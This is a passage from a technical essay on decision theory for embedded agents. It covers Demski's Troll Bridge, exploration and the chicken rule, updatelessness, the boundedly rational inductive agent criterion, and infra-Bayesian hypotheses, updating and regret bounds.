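This is close to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards people whom it expects to leave money behind. The same effect appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An exploring agent facing an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it finds that it does better when it randomly defects. It therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this.

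Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up. Such an agent can avoid pressing a suspicious button, but it is no longer guaranteed to learn in general, so theorists have to assume something else, such as that no action is catastrophic. People usually get by without trying everything because they assume the world is regular. A commenter on *What would I do*, a post about agents that predict themselves, notes that logic doesn't justify this assumption. The universe could reward anyone who dives into a sewer, and someone who never dives wouldn't find out.

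### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which the chicken rule and exploration themselves cause the difficulty. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth +10, and wading is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, for a payoff of −10.

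In the first version, the agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that PA proves X and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must then have also found a proof that crossing has a higher payoff. Since PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by working through the agent's program. So PA is inconsistent, the bridge blows up, and the agent gets −10. Therefore, if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, so the agent wades through the stream.

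A proof-based agent's refusal to cross the bridge is partly defensible, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski objects that the agent refuses because it is certain the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The probabilistic version is worse. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff and gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if this rule is what made the agent cross. Suppose again that X has a proof and the agent crosses. Its expected payoff from crossing was −10, which is less than 0, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross. The bridge then blows up, which makes X true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of X, so the agent refuses to cross however confident it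 is that its logic is consistent. Demski notes that the agent still wouldn't cross if the payoff were −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem. It isn't a good reason to cross either, so in that version the troll punishes it too, and a similar proof goes through. Demski reports, without giving the derivation, that a logical inductor with exploration may cross for a long time, collecting 10 almost every time, until it notices the Löbian proof and stops. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) is more tentative. It concludes that an inductor whose probability for a statement jumps to 100% as soon as the statement has a proof "probably converges to failure", and that the original kind of inductor appears to have a loophole that allows failure. The first kind is much like the repair that the commenter proposed for five-and-ten.

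One reader of Demski's post thought the agent was sane to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replied that a chess player who asks what would follow from a move has to work out the consequences without presuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, and it would look insane only because the player avoids it. This seems right to me, and it applies to far more than Troll Bridge. But Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. The chicken rule creates the vulnerability, but dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common.

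### Counterfactuals that don't come from conditioning

All of these agents evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what they know and seeing what follows. Demski's 2021 proposal separates evaluating an action from adding it to what the agent knows. The agent would have counterfactual expectations of its own, which needn't change when it proves something about an action. In Troll Bridge, even if it proved that crossing leads to −10, it could still expect +10 from crossing. It would then cross because crossing looked good, which isn't a dumb reason. So the step from "there is a proof that crossing leads to −10" to "crossing leads to −10" fails, and so does the proof that depends on it.

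However, Demski claims that he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He therefore wants the two to agree in real situations, but not by definition, so that they can still differ inside a hypothetical argument like the one above.

Getting an agent to learn such counterfactuals is difficult. Demski considers a Newcomb problem with a small box that holds $1 and a big box that holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Suppose the agent is initially undecided, with a 50% chance of taking only the big box. On a physical view of causes, the contents are already fixed, so taking only the big box is worth $5 on average and taking both is worth $6. On a logical view, the prediction matches the choice, so the same options are worth $10 and $1. The logical view turns out to be right about whichever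 action the agent takes. For example, if it takes only the big box, it receives $10.

But this doesn't make the logical view win. The agent now knows that the big box was full, so on the physical view the action it didn't take is worth $11. No evidence about that action will arrive, so if the physical view dominated the market to begin with, the price stays near $11. A trader who bet on $1 has probably lost the money permanently. An ordinary conditional contract would have returned the stake, but its price also responds to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski wants a contract that returns the stake but whose price doesn't respond to proofs in this way. He had not constructed one, and he described the whole proposal as a work in progress.

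He also doubted that anyone could pose an interesting Troll Bridge for agents that don't reason logically, and he counted the infra-Bayesian agents of the next section among them. Their immunity, if they have it, may therefore not explain how a logical reasoner should think about the bridge, though this isn't a defect in the agents.

### Keeping to a policy chosen earlier

Even with good counterfactuals, an agent may regret having learned something. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a much more powerful predictor doesn't know it. The agent takes the 5 or the 10 as before, but when the bit is 1 it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

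If the reward is $100, the best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, which earns $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. An agent that decides after seeing the bit won't follow this policy. When the bit is 0, there is no reward at stake, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it earns $10 in both cases.

Garrabrant compares this with keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question so that refusing won't give them away when they do have something to hide. He also thinks the failure matters for AI systems that can modify themselves. Before learning the bit, such an agent would want to commit to the better policy, so it would rewrite itself to use a different decision theory.

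For a Bayesian, updateless decision theory is a known answer. The agent uses its prior, its beliefs before any observation, to choose a policy that assigns an action to each thing it might learn. A logical inductor has no such prior. It also learns the results of computations, and its early prices aren't a set of coherent possibilities that later prices narrow down. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to fix this by making the agent uncertain about which logical theory it was in. This failed because that uncertainty is different from uncertainty about the outcome of a computation.

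More recent work has returned to idealised agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, and studies several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the resulting theorem shows that such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a condition on an inductor, with an error that vanishes only on average over time. I think this is the right problem to work on, because logical induction was meant to remove the assumption of omniscience. But the condition doesn't follow from the logical induction criterion, and the five-and-ten example shows how much can depend on the difference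 between the two.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, suggests that, before any proof is available, an agent could use logical induction to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate. The agent would still need another rule to decide how to respond.

### A criterion for choices

The problems above all come from asking what reward an untaken action would have given. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this question in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by defining rewards only for the options the agent picks. On each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1.

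The agent also states an estimate eₜ of the reward it is about to get. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. On each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions.

The *no overestimation* criterion requires that the agent's estimates eₜ not exceed its rewards rₜ on average in the long run. For any ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must stay below ε once T is large enough.

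*Coverage.* The agent rejects a hypothesis on round t if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, so that hₜ > eₜ. It may do this finitely often without any justification. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested it, which means that it followed the recommendation on some set M of rounds, and the tests must have gone badly. The record of the hypothesis up to round T is

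Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds t in M up to T,

and this record must fall without limit over the rounds on which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

The criterion solves the five-and-ten problem. Let the 5 pay 0.5 and the 10 pay 1. The hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 is always correct, so its record can never go below zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, which requires taking the 10 on nearly every round. A hypothesis that says the 10 is worthless has no effect, because its promise of 0 never exceeds the agent's estimate.

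Oesterheld and colleagues use a harder example to show why they gave up on an ideal, omniscient agent. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know the value of each option and always take the better one, because whichever it takes, the other pays more. A BRIA learns to take the sure 1/2, because the hypothesis that recommends this option is always right that it pays 1/2.

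An algorithm can provably meet the criterion, again by making programs compete for money. On each round, the hypotheses enter an auction, and each bids its promise, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i on round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always eventually afford another test. The total handed out per round shrinks to zero, so the agent's average overestimation does too.

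The algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and in general this extra time is necessary. If a BRIA ran within the same time limit, one of the hypotheses could simulate it, promise a reward of 1 and always recommend something other than what the agent was about to choose. The agent would never test this hypothesis and so wouldn't cover it.

### Lotteries, predictors and games

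The criterion implies several properties one would want in a rational agent. If some option on each round guarantees a reward that an efficient program can identify, a BRIA comes to earn at least that much on average, so nobody can extract money from it forever. If an option is a lottery whose expected reward is efficiently computable, the agent comes to earn at least the average of those expected rewards. The same holds for pseudorandom lotteries. For example, suppose that on round t the agent can take a known amount xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1. If the agent lacks the resources to predict these digits, it learns to take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the sure amount when xₜ is above 1/2.

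A BRIA also learns to take only the big box in Newcomb's problem, because the hypothesis that recommends this earns the reward it promised. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the BRIA criterion to the usual aim in learning theory, minimising regret, which is the gap between what a learner earned and what it could have earned. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, since option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 earns 1/4 but has no regret. Regret minimisation therefore picks the policy that earns the least.

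So an exact standard exists for choices as well as beliefs, and programs can meet it, although the setting is narrower than an embedded agent's. A BRIA maximises the reward on the present round and ignores the effect on later ones. It also has to keep exploring. Suppose a hypothesis keeps recommending the button that destroys the world and predicts a reward of 1. An agent with a lower estimate can keep rejecting this hypothesis only if it never stops testing the button, though the tests may become rarer.

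Like logical induction, the criterion is weak in finite time. An agent that meets it eventually bets sensibly on digits of pi but needn't do so at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell a reasoner at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture in practice. The criterion also constrains only beliefs about rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version could give the coherence properties of a logical inductor, and conjecture that one could construct BRIAs using inductors with pseudorandom exploration. A positive answer to the question or a proof of the conjecture would connect the two standards. The auction resembles the market of traders, but this is weak evidence that the two standards converge on one ideal, because logical induction partly inspired Oesterheld and colleagues.

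The result on games counts against uniqueness. Two BRIAs that play each other repeatedly can settle on almost any pattern of play in which each earns more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed move. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0, each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Two BRIAs can cooperate on nearly every round of this game, whereas many learning rules end in mutual defection. But another pair can settle on a pattern in which the first player is the lone defector on 70% of rounds and the second on the other 30%, so the first earns about 0.7 and the second about 0.3.

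The proof of this result shows how the second player can accept such a deal. It sets its estimate a little above 0.2 and tests more ambitious hypotheses only on rounds when the first player is punishing it. The hypotheses do badly, but the player has still met its obligation to test them, because the criterion doesn't require the tests to be fair. Oesterheld and colleagues considered requiring random tests, which would be fair, but decided against it because a theory of choice shouldn't depend on a source of unpredictable randomness. They leave open whether the frequencies of play in such games converge to the equilibria that game theorists study.

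## Infra-Bayesianism: a world too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses

A logical inductor forecasts, and a boundedly rational inductive agent picks whatever gives the most reward in the current round, but neither plans ahead. A planner needs to know how the world would respond to a whole course of action. Classical theories of planning assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right, but an agent that is part of a larger world can't rely on that. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, drops this assumption. A hypothesis may describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent chooses the course of action with the best guaranteed result.

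### Why every hypothesis is wrong somewhere

An embedded agent can't store an exact model of a world that contains it. Diffractor and Vanessa (the online names of Appel and Kosoy) point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the agent couldn't compute the model's predictions either, since the world may contain more complex agents. Every hypothesis the agent can use is therefore wrong somewhere. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

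Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a third of the time and that it does so two thirds of the time, and the coin is really fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 100, so the agent favours one of its two false hypotheses at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. At some later time the lead will switch, and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis.

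Suppose that before each toss the agent can pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands on the side it chose. Whenever the counts of heads and tails so far differ, the agent values one of the tickets at more than 55 cents and buys it. Each ticket is actually worth 50 cents, so the agent keeps losing an average of 5 cents per ticket, however much data it gets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as confidently wrong beliefs, unreliable decisions and unbounded regret.

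Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would fix this agent, but no added hypothesis would fix an agent whose world contains people, markets and other machines.

### Uncertainty without a probability

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the alternative with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. For each urn, one ticket pays $100 if a random ball is red and another pays $100 if it is black. People usually value the two tickets for the same urn equally but value the tickets for the unknown urn less. A Bayesian can't do this, because whatever probability p they give to red, the tickets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn.

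Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that a person can't express as a single probability. A set of probabilities can represent it. Suppose an agent allows any probability of red between 30% and 70% for the unknown urn and values each ticket by its worst case. The red and black tickets are each worth $30, because either color might have a probability of only 30%. For the known urn, the set contains only 50%, so both tickets are worth $50.

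Worst-case values don't add up the way a Bayesian's expected values do. The two tickets for the unknown urn are worth $30 each, but together they are worth $100, because one of them is sure to pay. Randomising can also help, which it never does for a Bayesian. If the agent can take one ticket for free and tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its expected winnings are $50 whatever the mixture.

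This agent is safe from a Dutch book on these tickets, because it buys a ticket for at most $30 and sells one for at least $70. But it might pass up a certain profit. If it is offered the red ticket for $40 and then the black ticket for $40, and considers each offer alone, it will refuse both, although buying both would earn a sure $20. For this reason infra-Bayesian agents evaluate whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible history. In the worst case, accepting both offers earns $20 and refusing both earns $0, so the agent accepts both.

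### Hypotheses and the decision rule

In the simplest version, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis H assigns to each policy π a set of probability distributions over histories, H(π). The value of the policy is

V(π) = min E_μ[reward], taken over all distributions μ in H(π),

and the agent chooses a policy with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. The set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. This costs nothing, because an average of two numbers is never lower than both of them, so adding mixtures doesn't change the worst case.

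The agent can also have ordinary uncertainty about which hypothesis holds. If a fair coin decides which urn the ball comes from, the red ticket is worth $40, the average of $50 and $30. If the agent has no idea how someone will choose the urn, it merges the two sets, and the ticket is worth $30. Aryal and colleagues explain that the two operations can be nested in any way, so the agent can average where it has grounds for a probability and take the worst case where it doesn't.

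Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues trace them to Levi (1980) and Walley (1991), and engineers have planned against worst-case models of machines and processes since at least 2005. Kosoy and Appel needed something more general because they wanted an agent that could also learn from its observations without abandoning its plans.

### Why updating has to remember what didn't happen

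The obvious way to update a set, applying Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it, fails. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with an example about a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two worlds. In the copy world, it gets 1 point for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reverse-heads world, it gets half a point if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

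Before the toss, the best policy is to always say "tails". It earns an average of 0.5 in the copy world and 0.75 in the reverse-heads world, so its worst case is 0.5. The policy of naming the side that came up earns 1 and 0.25 in those worlds, so its worst case is 0.25.

Now the coin shows heads. Both worlds gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes' theorem leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" earns 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

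The reason was in the half of the plan that didn't happen. Had the coin shown tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in the copy world but only 0.5 in the reverse-heads world. The agent is therefore already better off in the copy world, and it is the reverse-heads world that it should guard against. To keep this information, Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution μ with a generalised one, a pair (λμ, b), in which λ is a weight and b is a fixed bonus. A pair values a reward f at λE_μ[f] + b. On an observation L, the update is

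(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]),

where L is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the others, μL is μ with the ruled-out histories removed, and g is the total reward. Whatever the agent would have earned in the ruled-out histories moves into the bonus. A rescaling then ensures that a certain reward of 0 has value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has value 1.

In the example, the rescaled pairs have equal weights, with a bonus of 0.5 for the copy world and none for the reverse-heads world. The agent now earns at least 0.5 by saying "tails" and may earn 0 by saying "heads", so it says "tails", as it had planned.

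This rule makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. A Bayesian can update without a reward function, but an infra-Bayesian needs both its reward function and its plans for situations that never arose. If the hypothesis contains a single distribution, the bonus no longer affects any choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem. Otherwise the dependence is necessary for consistency. The rule also gives the agent a starting point from which to choose a policy and a way of sticking to it, both of which a logical inductor lacked in Garrabrant's example of the secret bit. The agent gets these by working out everything its hypotheses imply about every policy, which a logical inductor is not assumed to be able to do.

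### A hypothesis about half of the world

Diffractor and Vanessa's example of a partial hypothesis is "every other bit is a 0". Suppose a bit appears each day, and the agent may guess 0, guess 1 or pass beforehand. A right guess earns $1, a wrong guess costs $1, and passing earns nothing. Let H be the set of all distributions in which the bit is certain to be 0 on even days. H doesn't constrain the bits on odd days, so they may come from a machine far more powerful than the agent and may depend on the agent's earlier actions.

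The best policy under H is to guess 0 on even days and pass on odd days, which guarantees an average of 50 cents a day. No policy guarantees more, because the odd bits might be fair coin tosses, and guessing those makes no money on average.

The agent doesn't need to know H in advance. Suppose it starts with 1,000 hypotheses like H, each of which requires a 0 on a different set of days, and at least one of them is true. It can guess 0 whenever a hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted requires a 0, and pass otherwise. Every wrong guess refutes at least one hypothesis, and a true one is never refuted, so the agent makes at most 999 wrong guesses. If H is true, then after a million days the agent has earned at least $499,001 whatever the odd bits are, compared with the $500,000 guaranteed under H.

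A Bayesian could do equally well here with the hypothesis "0 on even days, coin tosses on odd days". It can fail when the unmodelled part of the world carries more information. Suppose odd days bring a decimal digit, which is 7 every time, and the agent still bets only on the even bits. One of its two hypotheses is that even bits are always 0 and digits are uniformly random. The other is that each even bit is 1 with probability 60% and each digit is 7 with probability 90%. For each pair of days, a 0 and then a 7, the first hypothesis gives a probability of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the second gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the agent starts with equal credence in both, after ten pairs it favours the second by more than 300,000 to 1. So it guesses 1 on even days and is wrong every time, although its first hypothesis predicted those bits perfectly.

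An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that fixes the even bits and leaves the digits open loses nothing when the 7s arrive, because it never assigned them a probability. A logical inductor has the same strength, since a trader can bet on the even bits alone. Logical induction was developed for limited deduction and infra-Bayesianism for planning, so the fact that they share this feature is mild evidence that any good theory of a small reasoner in a big world will need it.

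### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent small box holds $1,000. An opaque big box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. Evidential decision theory, which considers what an action is evidence for, recommends taking only the opaque box. Agents who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, and agents who take both leave with $1,000.

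An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent actually does, so it can't represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe the problem as a set of two ordinary environments, one in which the predictor has filled the opaque box and one in which the box is empty. This set isn't enough by itself, because Murphy would always choose the empty box, and the agent would take both boxes to be sure of $1,000.

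So they add a rule. If the agent's action ever contradicts the prediction, the agent goes to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected both (opaque box empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the worst environment for the agent, so he never picks one in which the prediction is wrong. The prediction therefore matches whatever the agent chooses, and the agent takes only the opaque box. The agent never receives the Nirvana reward, which only removes the contradictory cells of the table from Murphy's options.

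Diffractor and Vanessa called this a "weird hack that happens to work", but later found that it follows directly from a more elegant form of the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses that later form. The probabilities in a generalised distribution may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward. A contradiction contributes no loss, so Murphy gains nothing from it, and infinite rewards are no longer necessary.

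The device doesn't depend on pessimism either. An agent that assumed the best case would also take one box if contradicting the prediction brought infinite punishment. The device rules out worlds in which the prediction is wrong, and in Newcomb's problem this amounts to evidential decision theory with no credence in such worlds.

The two differ in a problem known as XOR blackmail. There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost $1 million. An honest blackmailer, who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent, sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and it won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying when the letter arrives, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. But an agent that pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without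 termites, so its average loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses loses only the $10,000 that termites cost it on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses. It does pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin, asks for $100 on heads, and on tails gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $4,950 on average, but both classical theories recommend keeping the $100 once the coin has landed on heads.

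The method fails when Murphy can keep a false prediction from being tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one of them only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. The best policy is to take just that box, which earns the million. But Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes if it sees the million. The box is then empty, so the agent never gets to prove the prediction wrong and never reaches Nirvana. Murphy can do this against every policy, so no policy guarantees more than $1,000.

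The problem disappears in the long run if the predictor is slightly unreliable. If it fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, then over 500 rounds an agent with the good policy has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one full box and contradicting the false prediction. Murphy does better to let the prediction be true, so the good policy becomes optimal with enough rounds. In a single round, the good policy guarantees no more than always taking both boxes does.

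Pseudocausality is the condition that separates these cases. It fails when some bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise for an agent with the bad policy. Where pseudocausality holds, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that the infra-Bayesian optimum approaches the true optimum over many rounds. An agent following functional decision theory picks the output that would be best for its decision procedure to give wherever that procedure is computed. This gives the right answer in all of these problems, but nobody has defined the theory precisely enough to run as a program that learns.

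### What such an agent can learn

Regret compares what an agent earned with some benchmark, and in infra-Bayesian learning the benchmark is a guarantee. Suppose the agent chooses an action on each of T rounds and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a convex set of distributions over observations to each action, and v(M) is the best worst-case reward per round that any action has under M. Appel and Kosoy define the regret against M as

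max ( T·v(M) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] ), taken over all environments consistent with M.

An environment is consistent with M if it always draws its observations from one of the distributions M allows. It may switch between them in any way, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. A regret bound of √T means the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. After 10,000 rounds the total shortfall is at most about 100, which averages 1% of the maximum reward per round, and after a million rounds the average is at most about 0.1%.

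In Newcomb's problem, an agent's regret depends on the benchmark. By the usual measure, an agent that always takes both boxes has no regret, as in the variant that Oesterheld and colleagues studied. Under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the same agent's regret is $999,000 a round. An agent that considers this hypothesis can have low regret in repeated play only by learning to take one box.

Kosoy proved the first of these results for "imprecise bandits". A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. In her version, each arm has a fixed but unknown set of possible outcome distributions, and the distribution can change arbitrarily within that set from round to round. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a constant expected number of trips in total to the beach and the cinema, but the split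 between the two changes unpredictably, partly in response to the light settings. Standard bandit theory can't handle this, because it requires either that each setting has a fixed distribution of results or that results vary smoothly with the settings.

Her algorithm has a regret of about √T in such problems, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with the best settings for the worst driver behaviour. When there is a clear gap between the best arm and the rest, the regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. The algorithm is related to a standard method that acts on the most favourable estimate the data still allow. The agent therefore assumes the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and this optimism makes it explore.

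The result depends on strong assumptions about the hypotheses. They must form a family with finitely many dimensions, and each must constrain only the average outcome, through linear equations. An example is "Trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average 10,000". The result doesn't cover "This arm pays at least 60 cents on average", which is an inequality, and Kosoy notes that hypotheses of this kind often allow only poor guarantees. In most cases the agent must also observe more than its reward.

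Appel and Kosoy improved on this in 2025. For the same problems, their regret grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis family, where Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. They also treat tasks with many steps, in which an agent moves between S states for H steps, with A actions available, and then starts again. Nature picks the probabilities of each move from an unknown set. Over T such episodes their regret is about H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). When the number of episodes goes up a hundredfold, the new bound goes up tenfold and the old one about twentyfold. (They also assume a limit on the total reward in an episode, which accounts for one factor of H.)

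An agent learns a family of hypotheses if its regret grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. Whether it can do this depends on how much reward it can lose while it still can't tell the hypotheses apart. If this loss shrinks like some power of the remaining difference between them, and the agent can estimate well enough, it can learn the family. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of that difference, no algorithm can learn the family. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, so the exact rates are still unknown.

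The estimation method is a prediction market, for which Appel and Kosoy credit earlier work, including a paper by the inventors of logical induction. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside what it allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so the forecasts can't violate a true model for long. Each round can add at most 1 to the total error, and with a million models the total is at most about 19 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

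Another bettor profits when forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose a true model guarantees at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm always pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. This forecast is consistent with the model, so nothing would correct it without the additional bettor. Logical induction's central device thus proved useful for a different theory, but Appel and Kosoy borrowed it, so the two theories did not arrive at it independently.

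In these settings, the best guaranteed reward remains available in every round or episode, whatever the agent did before, so the agent can experiment without losing access to it later. The results therefore leave open how an agent should learn when one mistake may be permanent.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

An agent that guarded against every possible world would have no reason to do anything, since crossing the road is fatal in some possible world and staying put is fatal in another. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because Murphy can choose only from the distributions that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy treats Murphy as a metaphor for whatever the agent can't model, not as a belief that the world is hostile.

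Appel and Kosoy have a stronger answer for agents that learn. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. In the game with bits, suppose the odd bits are always 1. If the agent's hypotheses include "the bits alternate", it will earn close to $1 a day instead of 50 cents. If they don't, it may pass on every odd day forever, even though the same bit keeps turning up. So the agent is cautious only where it has no good hypothesis, and the force of the objection depends on how rich its hypotheses are. Adding hypotheses requires little extra data, because the estimation error grows only with the logarithm of their number.

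This answer works only in the long run. For a single decision, the value of a ticket on the unknown urn depends on the range of probabilities the agent uses. A range of 30% to 70% makes it worth $30 and a range of 20% to 80% makes it worth $20, and the theory doesn't determine which to use. Bayesians have the same problem when choosing a prior, so this is no reason to prefer Bayesianism, but it is a reason to doubt that infra-Bayesianism picks out one ideal reasoner.

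The worst-case rule isn't the only candidate either. Another rule, minimax regret, chooses the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the red ticket costs $40. If red has a probability of 30%, buying loses an average of $10, and if it has a probability of 70%, refusing forgoes an average of $30. Minimax regret therefore favours buying the ticket, while the worst-case rule favours refusing it. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung have developed a version of minimax regret for weighted sets of probabilities, which are close to the generalised distributions of infra-Bayesianism. The reply in the discussion of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* is that minimax regret combines badly with learning. In support, Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, in multi-step tasks, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of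 the task, whatever the algorithm. That is a good reason to prefer the worst-case rule for an agent that has to learn over many steps, but it doesn't apply to someone who faces the urn once.

Computation is a more serious difficulty for a theory of embedded agents. A partial hypothesis may be much easier to state than a full model of the world, but the agent still has to find the best policy against the worst case. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for multi-step tasks isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could have regret proportional to √T. Aryal and colleagues have built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corner points of each set, which are enough to find the worst case. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical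 agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and that it took one box in Newcomb's problem. Since the agent is designed to maximise its worst case, these results show that the theory can be implemented, but not that it would help with a problem of realistic size.

The theory also takes as given which actions and observations belong to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, someone had to write into the hypothesis that the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy. An agent that started with only a physical description of the world, including the predictor, would have to discover that a computation inside the predictor matches its own.

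## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: finding the agent inside a physical theory

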